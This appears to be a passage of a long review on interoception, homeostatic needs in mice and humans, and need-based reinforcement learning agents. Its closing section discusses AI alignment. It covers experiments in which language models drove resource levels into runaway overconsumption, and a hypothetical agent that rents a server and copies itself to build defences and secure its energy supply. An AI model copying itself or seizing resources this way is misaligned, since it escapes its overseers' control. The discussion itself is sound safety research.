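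Like hunger, the mice's need for company grew with deprivation and shrank when satisfied. It is still unclear whether too much company becomes unpleasant, because switching on the reunion neurons in mice that already had company didn't make them avoid each other.

Social need differs most from hunger in what the brain can measure. Blood carries signals about energy and water, but nothing in it indicates whether another mouse is nearby, so the brain must infer this from the senses. Liu and colleagues tested the senses separately. Blind and sighted mice of the same strain had similar rebounds. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider, but couldn't touch them, had about as large a rebound as mice in complete isolation. Mice that couldn't detect certain pheromones behaved normally. But a drug that dulled touch made the rebound last longer, and mice that lacked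 some types of touch neuron had a smaller rebound.

The researchers then gave isolated mice a tunnel lined with soft cloth. After 30 trips through it, the mice sought less contact with other mice, while trips through a bare tunnel had no such effect. The cloth also reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation neurons the researchers recorded, though they recorded only 15. Like saccharin, the cloth activates a detector without supplying what the detector evolved to detect. But saccharin leaves a rat as hungry as before, whereas the cloth reduced the need for company. The body has no separate store of company that could run low and restore that need.

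Touch may matter less in other species, and even in other strains of mice, since one strain with a weaker rebound showed no preference for the cloth tunnel. A phone call can also relieve a person's loneliness without touch, but this requires a learned concept of the caller.

Stimulating only the fibres that run from the isolation neurons to the arcuate nucleus, where the AgRP hunger neurons are, made mice eat less. So one drive can suppress another within the hypothalamus, without any reasoning about which matters more.

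### Hormones that prepare a parent

In mice, pregnancy hormones strengthen the drive to care for young before the mother gives birth. In *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023) timed how quickly females carried stray pups back to the nest. Virgins took about eight minutes on average, but females in late pregnancy took 40 seconds. Females without ovaries met pups just as often but didn't get faster, so practice doesn't explain the change. Most of the changes in behaviour lasted at least a month after birth, when the hormones had returned to their usual levels.

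The researchers traced the change to neurons in the medial preoptic area that make the peptide galanin. Two pregnancy hormones act on them. Estradiol lowers the neurons' background activity but makes them easier to excite, and progesterone gives them more incoming connections. The neurons then respond more selectively to pups. When the researchers deleted the receptor for either hormone only in these neurons, virgin mice behaved as before, but pregnancy no longer increased care for pups. The deficit persisted after the mice gave birth.

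This is allostasis in the wide sense, because the change comes before there are any pups to care for, but it protects the offspring rather than the mother's own body. It also bears on Turner's doubt that interoception could help explain love for family, because a signal from inside the body prepares the mother to respond to her young. She still has to recognise them by other senses.

The review *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* notes that experience alone, and not just hormones, can produce high levels of parental care, and that researchers know much less about fathers. In mothers, changes in grey matter volume follow hormone levels and correlate with how responsive the mothers later are to infants. This is consistent with the mouse results, but a correlation can't show that the hormones cause the attachment.

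### From detecting a person to wanting approval

Neither mouse study explains why someone would want the respect of a person they have never met. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes tries to explain such wishes in terms of innate circuits, starting with crude detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking. This first step is well supported, because nearly all animals have innate behaviours that they direct only at their own species.

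Byrnes then conjectures that these detectors all switch on a single signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which means roughly "I am thinking of another person", and that a learned predictor can also switch it on when the person is absent. He guesses that the signal comes from the medial preoptic hypothalamus, where Liu and colleagues found their neurons. Those neurons are poor candidates because they responded specifically to isolation and reunion with familiar mice. Meeting an unfamiliar female didn't have the same effect, but Byrnes's signal should respond to both familiar and unfamiliar individuals.

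The next step is the most original and the least tested. Suppose a woman sees her brother wince. Her cortex has learned what pain in her own body is like, and a predictor has learned to signal that pain to her brainstem. Byrnes proposes that when she looks at her brother, her cortex stops attending to signals from her own body for a fraction of a second. Its model of bodily feelings shifts to match what he seems to feel, and the predictor signals his pain instead of hers. The "another person" signal distinguishes the two. On this account, innate circuits can respond to another person's pain or fear because they already respond to those states in one's own body, but they can't respond directly to what the other person sees or thinks.

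Byrnes next adds two quantities, one for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and one for how much is at stake. In simplified form, the reward is

$$r = a\,f\,p,$$

where $p$ is how pleased the other person seems, $f$ runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and $a$ is the observer's momentary physiological arousal. If $a$ is 1 and the other person's distress is −5, the reward is −4 for a friend with an $f$ of 0.8 and +4 for an enemy with an $f$ of −0.8. Sympathy and spite then come from the same circuit. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they were friendly with. This supports a role for friendship, but he concedes that it doesn't require any simulation of feelings, because the sound of a happy rat might simply be rewarding.

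The same circuit explains the wish for approval. Eye contact strongly activates the detectors, and someone who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. The circuit is therefore most active when other people's feelings are about oneself, so people learn to want others to be pleased *with them*. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes adds that a thought alone can trigger the reward, as when someone realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment. He likewise explains pride as the reward from imagining how good one would look to people one admires.

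Evolutionary psychologists have reached a similar view of what pride is for. In Estrada's report for the University of California, Santa Barbara, on a 2018 study, lead author Daniel Sznycer describes pride as an internal reward that draws people towards acts that others value. His co-author Leda Cosmides adds that people need to anticipate what will bring approval, not just discover it afterwards. This agreement about pride's function is not evidence for Byrnes's circuit, and Cosmides belongs to the school that Byrnes expects to reject his view of the cortex.

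Byrnes calls the later steps speculative and "oversimplified at best". He guesses that people with weak arousal responses care more about status relative to compassion, which would be fairly easy to check. His account also implies that people can relieve the discomfort of watching a friend suffer either by helping or by looking away. Byrnes suggests that people look away less than they might partly because they want others to see them as compassionate.

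### Do bodily signals guide choices?

Byrnes's account relies on thoughts that trigger bodily reactions, and the neurologist Antonio Damasio gave such reactions a role in all kinds of decisions. According to his 1991 somatic marker hypothesis, people associate a situation with the bodily state that accompanied it, such as the jolt of a large loss, and this association biases their choices in similar situations. Damasio gave a central role in this process to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Patients with damage there can have normal intelligence and memory but still make decisions that harm their long-term interests.

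*Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes the Iowa gambling task, which Damasio and his colleagues used to test such patients. A player starts with $2,000 and picks 100 cards from four decks. Each card from decks A and B wins $100, and each card from C and D wins $50, but some cards also carry a loss. Ten cards from A or B lose $250 overall, while ten from C or D gain $250. Healthy players gradually moved to C and D, but the patients kept preferring A and B.

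The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. Healthy players began to sweat before they picked from a bad deck. The patients reacted after wins and losses, but *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that they never began to sweat before a bad pick. According to *Sweating the small stuff*, patients with damage to the amygdala showed a similar pattern.

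The original researchers had also reported that healthy players chose well before they knew which decks were better, which suggested that bodily signals guided their choices before conscious knowledge did. Maia and McClelland questioned players more carefully in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004) and found that players reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. In their reply, *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues objected that the new study had tested no patients and hadn't measured skin conductance. They also argued that the hypothesis concerns the bodily processes, conscious or not, that occur between knowing something and acting on it. This is a reasonable defence, but it gives up the most striking evidence for the hypothesis, which was that players chose well before they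 knew which decks were better.

The patients' choices have other possible explanations. According to *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, deck B pays $100 on each of its first eight cards before a loss of $1,250 on the ninth, so a patient who had trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay would do badly even with normal bodily signals. Patients might also like risk more. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence point out that the evidence for the hypothesis comes largely from this one task.

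The hypothesis is also hard to refute. *Unconscious knowledge* explains that a marker can work through an "as-if body loop", in which the brain reproduces the effect of a bodily state without changing the body. Someone who chose well with no bodily reaction could be using that loop. The patients show that a person can reason normally and still choose badly, but not that a missing signal from the body is the cause.

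### Justice, mathematics and refusing food

Byrnes holds that all human goals, including justice, come directly or indirectly from innate rewards. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he points out that if programmers permanently set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero, it would act at random and never start fighting for justice. He also says researchers have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus for parenting, sociality and aggression. He appeals to Hume's law as well, the principle that facts about what is are not enough to conclude what ought to be.

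The argument from MuZero is good evidence that a learner like MuZero needs some reward, but it doesn't show which reward. Interest in mathematics might come from curiosity, approval or both. Hume's law is less relevant because it is about which conclusions follow logically, and the question here is what causes people to care.

A goal might also start with innate rewards and later become independent of them. Someone who took up mathematics to impress a teacher may still love it decades after the teacher's death. Byrnes replies that a desire lasts only while it continues to predict reward. Under the simple learning rule for reward prediction errors, with a learning rate of 0.1, a goal's value falls from 10 to about 1.2 after 20 occasions without reward. For the love of mathematics to survive, either the work must still be rewarding, for example because solving a problem is pleasurable, or the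 reward function itself must have changed. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) explores how social learning and repeated pairing with other rewards might cause such a change.

Others think social and abstract goals come mainly from culture and reasoning. Culture clearly supplies much of the content of these goals, since children in different societies learn different rules about what is fair. But *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval pass on norms by acting as reward and punishment. If so, culture determines which norms people learn, and an innate liking for approval helps make them care about those norms. Reasoning can then extend a norm, for example from friends to strangers, but only if the person already cares about the norm or about being consistent.

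Hunger strikes test these views, because the striker knowingly acts against one of the strongest bodily needs. In 1981 ten prisoners in Northern Ireland starved themselves to death in a dispute over their political status. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the reward from food is the amount by which it reduces drive. If drive is the square of the deficit, four units of food are worth 64 at a deficit of 10 and 304 at a deficit of 40. So the temptation to eat grows as the strike goes on, and the striker's commitment to the cause has to outweigh it each time someone offers a meal.

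Hunger strikes show that people don't act only to reduce bodily deficits, unless a lack of justice counts as one. They are consistent with Byrnes's view, because loyalty to comrades and the admiration of supporters could be innately rewarding enough to outweigh hunger. Isolated mice also eat less, though not by choice. A hunger striker's reasons explain why he refuses food instead of writing letters, but they don't fully explain why he cares enough to die.

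A hunger strike is usually a public act, so approval is almost impossible to rule out as a motive. Even if someone starved in secret, Byrnes could say that they imagined being admired. A better test would follow people in whom injury or illness had greatly weakened the response to approval and to other people's suffering. If they gradually stopped making sacrifices for principles they had held before, that would support Byrnes. If they kept making them for years, despite real hardship and with no other obvious reward, the principles would seem to no longer depend on the social rewards through which they were first learned.

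## What do artificial agents with internal needs learn to do?

Researchers can choose every need an artificial agent has, remove one and train the agent again. Nobody can do the same with a child, such as by removing its inborn liking for approval to see which principles it would still come to hold. Artificial agents are far simpler than animals, but they allow a direct test of whether rewards based on bodily needs produce the behaviour the theories predict.

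### From the homeostat to vulnerable machines

Ashby built an early machine of this kind, the homeostat, in 1948. It had four connected electrical units, each with a needle that had to stay near the middle of its range. When a disturbance pushed a needle too far, the unit switched between random electrical settings until the needles settled. The machine could find a stable arrangement that nobody had specified, but it couldn't predict disturbances.

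At about the same time, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built wheeled "tortoises" that returned to a lit hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. Later designers combined several needs with learning. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) describes a system by Konidaris and Barto whose reward summed several drives, giving extra weight to needs that were hard to meet. *Hedonic Value* (Cos, Cañamero and colleagues, 2013) explores how a measure of pleasure could help agents with needs to adapt. *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* describes an agent, modelled on desert lizards, that controls its internal temperature by moving to places with suitable conditions.

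In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a class of robots whose feelings would come from the state of their own bodies, and which would learn from experience instead of being prepared for every situation. They didn't report a working one. Such robots would be vulnerable, which *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) defines as having an internal state that affects the agent's ability to regulate that state. For example, a robot that slows down as its battery drains is vulnerable because it has more trouble reaching the charger when it most needs power.

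### A simulated animal with two nutrients

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal that has most of the features of modern agents with internal needs. Its body contains two imaginary nutrients, red and blue, each with a set point of 0. In the basic version, both levels fall by 0.00015 at every 0.05-second step. Eating a red or blue ball raises the matching nutrient by 0.1, which offsets about 33 seconds of decline. The animal dies if either level leaves the range from −1 to 1, so overeating can also kill it.

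A neural network controls the animal. It receives 27 numbers about posture and joints, 40 about the nearest balls in each direction, and two about the nutrients, which serve as interoception. Its output is a twisting force for each of eight joints. The reward at each step is

$$R_t = 100\,(d_t - d_{t+1}) - C_t, \qquad d = s_{\text{red}}^2 + s_{\text{blue}}^2,$$

where $s$ is the level of a nutrient and $C_t$ is a cost for effort and for tilting. The first part is the HRRL reward, with squared distance from the set point as the drive. The researchers trained the network with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used model-free method that gradually makes successful actions more likely. The animal has no separate world model.

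This reward doesn't include walking, but the animal has to move to reach food. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues describe whole-body movement as a side effect of regulating the internal state, and report that it emerged in earlier simulations. The penalty for tilting qualifies this, because it compares the animal's posture with an upright one that the researchers chose, which gives the animal substantial guidance on how to move. If the researchers measured tilt in radians, an animal leaning by one radian (57 degrees) would lose 3.3 points in the time that one ball lasts, compared with the 5 points it gains by eating a ball at a deficit of 0.3.

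Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues tested whether such an agent would balance its diet as animals do. When biologists give an animal only one food with the wrong mix of two nutrients, it has to eat too much of one or too little of the other. Some animals get as close as they can to their ideal intake. Others accept a surplus of one nutrient equal to their shortage of the other, and others regulate one nutrient and ignore the other. The simulated agents reproduced these patterns when they had the same reward but different metabolisms.

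This shows that the dynamics of the body can change behaviour as much as the reward does. But the researchers chose each metabolism to produce a particular pattern of behaviour. For example, they made an animal ignore one nutrient by holding its level constant, so there was nothing to regulate.

### Learning how the body works

In the original form of HRRL, the body doesn't change unless the agent acts, so an agent that reached its set point could stop for good. Laurencon and colleagues gave their agent a body that runs down continuously. The agent lives in a closed area and must discover the fixed locations of its resources. It can walk, run, turn, eat and sleep, and it builds up two kinds of fatigue. A tired agent can't run, a more tired one can't walk, and one that has gone too long without sleep can only sleep. This makes it vulnerable in Yoshida and Man's sense.

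The agent starts with a fixed drive function $d$ and two untrained neural networks. One learns $f$, which predicts how the agent's body and position will change after each action. The other learns $J$, the total discounted drive to expect from a given state onwards. Apart from occasional random choices, the agent picks the action $a$ that minimises

$$d(\text{next state}) + \nabla J \cdot f(\text{state}, a).$$

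The first term is the drive immediately after the action. The second measures how quickly the action moves the agent towards states with more or less future drive. After training, $J$ was lowest near whichever resource the agent was short of, so the agent had learned which places were good for which needs.

Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, tested a version with two resources, with set points of 1 and 2. After 6,000 steps, the agent was only beginning to hold the first resource near its set point. It approached the second set point by 8,000 steps, and its behaviour levelled off by about 14,000. Early in training, both levels fell below zero, but the agent continued learning. An animal might have died at that point, so the simulation avoids one of the hardest parts of learning to stay alive. Both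 studies present their method as a proof of concept and deliberately leave out standard techniques that would make learning more efficient.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a much more ambitious design with similar parts in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. An intrinsic cost, which training can't change, measures the agent's present discomfort, such as pain or hunger. A trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost. To plan, the agent uses a learned world model to predict the results of different action sequences, then chooses the sequence with the lowest total cost. Another module can change the weight of each cost to suit the situation. If a rat worked this way, a shortage of sodium could raise the weight on salt and immediately make a predicted salty taste attractive.

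A fixed cost is easier to define for Laurencon and colleagues' agent than for LeCun's. Their drive function receives internal variables whose meaning the programmers know. LeCun's intrinsic cost has to score states that the world model represents in a learned code, which is the difficulty that Turner described for genes. A designer could avoid this difficulty for battery charge by training the model to predict the battery reading, but no such reading exists for whether a person nearby is in distress, for example. Later work at Meta concentrated on the world model. With V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, a robot arm plans by comparing predicted scenes with a picture of the goal. A person supplies that picture, so the arm has no needs of its own.

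### Paying attention to the most urgent need

An agent may not be able to sense all its needs equally well. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to concentrate on the most urgent one. Their agent uses active inference, so it has preferred body states instead of a reward. It lives on a six-by-six grid with two food tiles and two water tiles. Its internal food and water levels start at 5 and fall by one at every step, and it dies if either reaches zero. Its air runs down while it stands on water. Running out of air isn't fatal, but it gives the agent a reason to move away. A fourth internal signal never changes and serves as a control.

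Each signal gives the true level with probability $\kappa$, called its precision. The uniform agent has a precision of 0.65 for all four signals. The attentive agent has 0.90 for whichever need it currently estimates to be most urgent and about 0.57 for each of the others, so the total is the same. Across 11 layouts, the attentive agent survived to the 60-step limit in 41.4% of its lives and the uniform agent in 19.9%. Even a planner given the environment's true workings survived only about 66% of the time. An agent that concentrated on its *least* urgent need did worse than the uniform one.

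Most of the advantage seems to come from planning rather than from better sensing. When Grimbly and colleagues hid the change in precision from the planner, survival fell by 20 percentage points, about half the benefit. When they let it affect only planning, the agent did at least as well as the full version. The likely reason is in the formula for scoring plans. The researchers had switched off the part of active inference that values information, so the agent scored a plan only by how well the predicted signals matched its preferences. An incorrect signal is equally likely to show any of the other five levels. Averaging over these possibilities multiplies the difference in score between any two body levels by

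$$\kappa - \frac{1-\kappa}{5}.$$

This is 0.88 for the attended need and 0.48 for each of the others, compared with 0.58 for every need in the uniform agent. The attended need therefore counts for nearly twice as much as any other when the agent plans. Simply giving the most urgent need a larger weight might work just as well, and Grimbly and colleagues suggest that as the next comparison.

The agents differed most when they failed to learn about the world. They normally learn what their observations mean as they go along, but in one test the researchers gave them a rigid starting model that new observations hardly changed. On three easy layouts, the attentive agent then survived 90.5% of scored lives, and the uniform agent survived none. Grimbly and colleagues explain that the agent updates its belief about its body separately from its world model. An agent with a wrong world model can therefore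 still tell that it is thirsty and give water priority. If its sense of urgency depended on the world model, a mistake about where the water was could also distort its judgement of how much it needed water.

This is a sensible reason to keep the two apart, but the experiment doesn't test it in isolation. The agent that attended to its least urgent need survived 49.2% of the time with the same rigid model, so uneven attention helped a good deal even when it was on the wrong need. The two also aren't fully separate, because the agent has to learn what its bodily signals mean as well as what is on the grid.

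Knowing what it needs doesn't help an agent much if it can't tell what is safe to eat. In another test, food sometimes turned to poison as the agent stepped on it. At the lowest rate of poisoning, the attentive agent survived 55.7% of the time and the uniform agent 22.2%. At the highest rate, they survived 8.4% and 4.3% of the time.

The claim that attention doubles survival also depends on the choice of layouts. Every agent died every time on the hardest layouts, where the farther resource was six squares from the start. On the five easiest layouts in the main comparison, the attentive agent survived 69.6% of the time, about 29 percentage points more than the uniform one. The researchers wrote the rule for directing attention by hand, and it works only if the agent's beliefs about its body are roughly right. They also report that the agent learns the signal it attends to about twice as fast,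 but according to their supplement, the attentive agent's model of hunger was more accurate from the first life, and both agents levelled off after about five lives.

### Seeing another agent's need and sharing it

Yoshida and Man tested whether an agent with needs would help another. In their simplest task, one agent controls all the food and its partner can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. Yoshida and Man define drive as surprise, as in active inference, with a preferred probability of 0.95 for high energy. Drive is therefore about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. At each step, the first agent can eat the food, which sets its own energy to high, or pass it, which sets its partner's energy to high. If it passes the food, its own energy has a 10% chance of falling from high to low.

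They trained the agent under four conditions:

| Condition | Can it observe its partner's energy? | Does its partner's drive count as its own? | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely shared |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely shared |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Shared often, whether or not its partner needed food |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Shared more selectively, when its partner's energy was low |

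With coupling, the agent's drive is

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}.$$

When an agent's own energy is high, passing food carries an expected penalty of 0.29 because of the risk to itself. Without coupling, the agent gains nothing in return, however much it knows about its partner. With coupling, feeding a partner with low energy lowers the agent's drive by about 1.5, so sharing is well worth the risk.

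The episode ended for both agents if either had low energy for ten steps in a row. This rule gave a selfish HRRL agent that was already at its set point no reason to keep its partner alive. HRRL rewards an agent for reducing its needs, not for surviving, and an agent at its set point can't gain anything by living longer because its future rewards can total at most zero.

The same contrast appeared in two larger environments. In one, the agent had to carry food along a row of five positions to a trapped partner. In the other, both agents moved freely, but accidents sometimes left one unable to move until the other fed it. Coupled agents learned to fetch food and bring it to their immobile partner.

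In these tests, the program gave agents direct access to each other's energy levels. Yoshida and Man then replaced this with an outward "expression" of five numbers. A fixed network, identical in both agents, produced the expression from each agent's energy. Each agent learned a decoder that inferred its own energy from its own expression, then applied that decoder to its partner's expression. In the row of five positions, coupled pairs survived for an average of about 2,100 to 2,800 steps, while agents that only observed lasted fewer than 400. Coupled agents with an untrained, random decoder still survived for 1,100 to 1,600 steps, which Yoshida and Man hadn't expected and can't yet fully explain. The method assumes that both agents show their needs in the same way, so it might fail between a robot and a person.

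The designers made the partner's need part of the coupled agent's own, so helping was close to built in, and the agents learned how to help. The failure of cognitive empathy is more informative because it shows that knowing another's need accurately isn't enough to motivate an agent to meet it. The coupling also worked at any distance, so an agent couldn't escape its partner's distress by moving away, whereas a person can look away.

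### A framework that nobody has built yet

In *Interoceptive machine framework*, Candia-Rivera (2026) proposes that a more complete system would need to estimate its own internal state, keep that state within limits, change how it learns and explores as its uncertainty changes, and adjust its goals when its internal state deviates. The internal variables could include energy, heat, strain on the motors or the system's uncertainty. A battery gauge alone wouldn't count as interoception, because the reading must also affect what the machine does.

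One part of the proposal subtracts an internal cost from the reward for a task:

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,c(v_t),$$

where $v_t$ is the internal state, $c$ measures how far it is outside its preferred range, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may stop success at the task from making up for severe internal damage. A subtraction doesn't guarantee that. If a job is worth 10 points and the damage costs 6, the machine still gains 4 by doing it. The cost would have to rise without limit near a dangerous state, or the designer would have to rule out such states altogether.

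The framework also lets a machine in trouble become either more cautious or more exploratory. Caution makes sense for a robot that knows where its charger is, while exploration makes sense if the charger has moved. Candia-Rivera cites biological evidence for both responses, but a builder must still decide when the machine should use each. These design proposals include equations but don't yet show that a machine with all the parts would work better than an ordinary one.

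### Compared with ordinary rewards

According to Laurencon and colleagues, Naoto Yoshida's group found in 2021 that a simple reward for capturing food didn't produce homeostasis. This is expected where overeating is harmful, since an agent that gets the same reward for every item has no reason to stop. Yoshida et al. (2021) also compared several rewards based on internal state in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*. The change in drive performed best, as one would expect from the early feedback it gives.

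A flat reward for food is a weak baseline for judging HRRL, because a programmer could write an ordinary reward that penalises both hunger and overeating, and it would be much the same as the HRRL reward. HRRL gives the programmer a systematic way to write one reward for several needs, but someone still has to choose the variables, set points and weights. Yoshida and colleagues also discuss work by Dulberg and colleagues, who gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete to choose the action. This seems to have been more efficient in complex environments, so combining all the needs into one reward may not be the best design, even for agents that have needs.

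Since the first HRRL simulations, researchers have given agents harder problems. Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, describe earlier studies as limited to small problems and extend the method to richer sensory input and continuous movement. Some agents now learn from camera-like images, and the 2025 review cites one study on a real-world system. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), agents that minimised their internal deviations and the cost of moving showed signs of planning when resources were sparse. A preprint, *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, claims that an agent can keep learning skills from bodily information and motivation alone.

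It is less clear that needs would make an agent learn a rich world model. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (Horibe and Yoshida, 2024) suggests that a network trained to keep its body stable in many environments could learn one without a separate module, but presents this as a hypothetical design. Yoshida (2025) proposes a small step in that direction and tests it on a simple choice task whose rewards change. Because reward in HRRL depends on the internal state, a network with memory could infer from its own bodily signals which actions have recently been rewarded.

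None of these agents combines bodily needs with a large language model or a world model trained on the scale of V-JEPA 2. Most have two to four internal variables and live in small simulated spaces where resources are always nearby. A fair, larger test would give two agents the same world model and amount of training, but base one agent's rewards on internal needs and give the other a carefully tuned ordinary reward. Researchers would then introduce a change that neither agent had met in training, such as a different rate of energy loss, and see which adapted with fewer failures.

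## Would goals modelled on bodily needs make AI systems safer?

A simulated agent that gets the same reward for every item of food has no reason to stop eating. Researchers in AI safety worry about the same failure in far more capable systems. Their standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system that keeps turning resources into as many paperclips as possible, even though this harms everyone else. An animal that has drunk enough stops drinking, so some researchers hope that goals modelled on bodily needs would help with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.

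### The case for needs

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues for such goals in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. He suggests a reward of the form

$$R = -\sum_i w_i\,(h^*_i - h_i)^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the current level of each thing the agent cares about, $h^*_i$ is its target and $w_i$ is its importance. This reward can't rise above zero, so an agent with everything on target has nothing more to gain. Asked for 100 paperclips, it would make about 100 and then rest. Making 110 would be as bad as making 90, whereas a maximiser would always prefer more.

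Having several needs also limits how far the agent pursues any one of them. With squared deviations and equal weights, reducing a deviation from 10 to 9 earns the agent 19 points, but reducing one from 2 to 1 earns only 3, so it prioritises the need furthest from its target. An agent that added up its food and water instead could make up for having no water by eating twice as much.

Pihlakas concedes that a need the agent can't meet would always be the furthest from its target, so it would take up all the agent's attention unless the agent could give up on it. He also accepts that some useful things have no natural limit, including money and protection against future risks.

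### How language models handled an upper limit

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models stay within such limits. It used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models released in 2024, and ran each model 10 times on each task, with 100 steps per run. At every step the model received the rules, the current levels and the history of its actions and rewards, then replied with how much to consume.

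In the simplest task, a single level had a target and changed at random by between −5 and +3 at each step. The model earned one point for each unit it consumed. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit between the two. At 11 units above the target, the model would lose 110 points per step until the level fell, so overeating would lower its score. Both models mostly kept the level near its target.

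With two independent levels, both models sometimes drove one of them far too high. In the most extreme run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe, GPT-4o mini began raising its consumption of the second resource by five units at almost every step. On step 99 it consumed 325 units, which left the level 10,984 units above a target of 100. It earned 325 points for consuming and lost about 110,000 for the excess. Yet in all the steps they print from this run, it kept the other level within 10 units of its target, so it hadn't simply lost track of the task. In another run it managed both levels well for about 40 steps before one began to climb. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that the models usually didn't recover once this started.

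Another task had no upper limits, but each extra unit of a resource was worth less than the one before. The model could divide up to 10 units per step between two resources. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 into the first resource from step 11 onwards. It earned about 254 points from harvesting, compared with about 337 for an even split, and by the end it was also losing 460 points per step for the imbalance. An explicit hint about balance improved performance, though some runs still failed.

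Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate the failures and don't report how often each one occurred. They also haven't published results for newer models. The experiment therefore shows that two older models could fail this way, but not how common the problem is in 2026.

The cause is uncertain too, but the models may be copying patterns in their own recent answers. In a task about a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini started harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation and was still doing so 60 steps later. A text predictor could also easily continue a sequence such as 20, 25, 30, 35. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours this explanation but leaves open why it happens only with more than one goal. Removing the history from the prompt would be a good test, because the models need only the current levels to choose well. If the runaway consumption continued, copying couldn't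 be the cause.

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) used a harder setting in which agents had to walk to food on a small grid. When more food was always better, GPT-4o mini scored 19.95, slightly above the 19.90 of a program with handwritten rules. When both too little and too much food were harmful, it scored −92.75, compared with 8.20 for the handwritten rules and −90.75 for an agent that moved at random. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each trained for about a million steps, did not do meaningfully better than the random agent.

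GPT-4o mini may have scored badly because it starved, rather than because it overate. When Pihlakas added a need for water, its negative score exactly doubled to −185.50, as we would expect if it neither ate nor drank. He also gave it only one trial per task and hid the rewards during the test. It had managed a single need well in the text version, so it may have found walking to the food, or acting without seeing the rewards, harder than respecting a limit.

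*SimulCost* (2026) gives a more practical example, in which language models chose settings for physics simulations and every attempt used more computation. Some models found an acceptable answer early but kept looking for the best one, even though they had been told that every attempt counted against them. Others stopped too soon. The models were poor at judging when a result was good enough, but they didn't always do too much.

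### How much protection is enough?

An agent with a target of exactly 100 paperclips may still do a great deal to make sure it has them. A commenter on *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* imagines an agent that could build a fortress around its paperclip bin to make theft slightly less likely. The agent is too lazy to build it, but it could cheaply rent a server, copy its own program without the laziness, and let the copy build the fortress. Having other needs wouldn't stop the agent, because it could meet them while the copy worked.

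The same problem arises with an ordinary bodily need. Suppose an agent needs one unit of energy a day, and its supply fails on 10% of days, independently. If it refills its reserve whenever the supply works, a reserve of $n$ days runs out only after $n+1$ failures in a row. The chance of being without energy on a given day is

$$p_n = 0.1^{\,n+1}.$$

The risk is 1% with a one-day reserve and one in a million with a five-day reserve, because each extra day removes 90% of what remains. An agent that needs only a limited amount of energy would therefore still benefit from protecting its supply further, however large its reserve.

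Penalising excess doesn't prevent stockpiling, because the penalty applies only to the level inside the body. A robot with a full battery can still fill a warehouse with spare ones. A designer could set a target for the warehouse too, but would have to do the same for money, copies of the program and anything else that could protect the robot.

A penalty for storing energy can limit how much an agent stockpiles. Suppose the agent loses 1,000 points for a day without energy and 0.01 points per day for each day's supply it stores. The fifth day of reserve saves only 0.009 points, less than the storage penalty, so the agent stops at four. If the storage penalty were a hundred times smaller, the agent would stop at six, so even a large reduction in the penalty increases the reserve only modestly. But an agent will never stop if it treats running out as infinitely bad or if storage carries no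 penalty.

The designer can also state how much risk is acceptable. If the acceptable chance of running out of energy is one in 10,000 per day, the agent needs a reserve of only three days. It would then average about one day without energy over 30 years. If the designer instead limits the risk over the agent's whole life, a longer-lived agent needs a larger reserve.

These calculations assume that failures are independent, but real failures often aren't. If there is also a 1% chance each year of a month-long outage, a five-day reserve leaves a risk of about one in 1,500 on a given day, hundreds of times higher than one in a million. A somewhat larger reserve then helps very little, and the agent has more reason to take control of the supply, which is more worrying than stockpiling batteries. An agent can't rule out such outages, and in Candia-Rivera's framework the body's own changes include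 a random term, so some uncertainty always remains.

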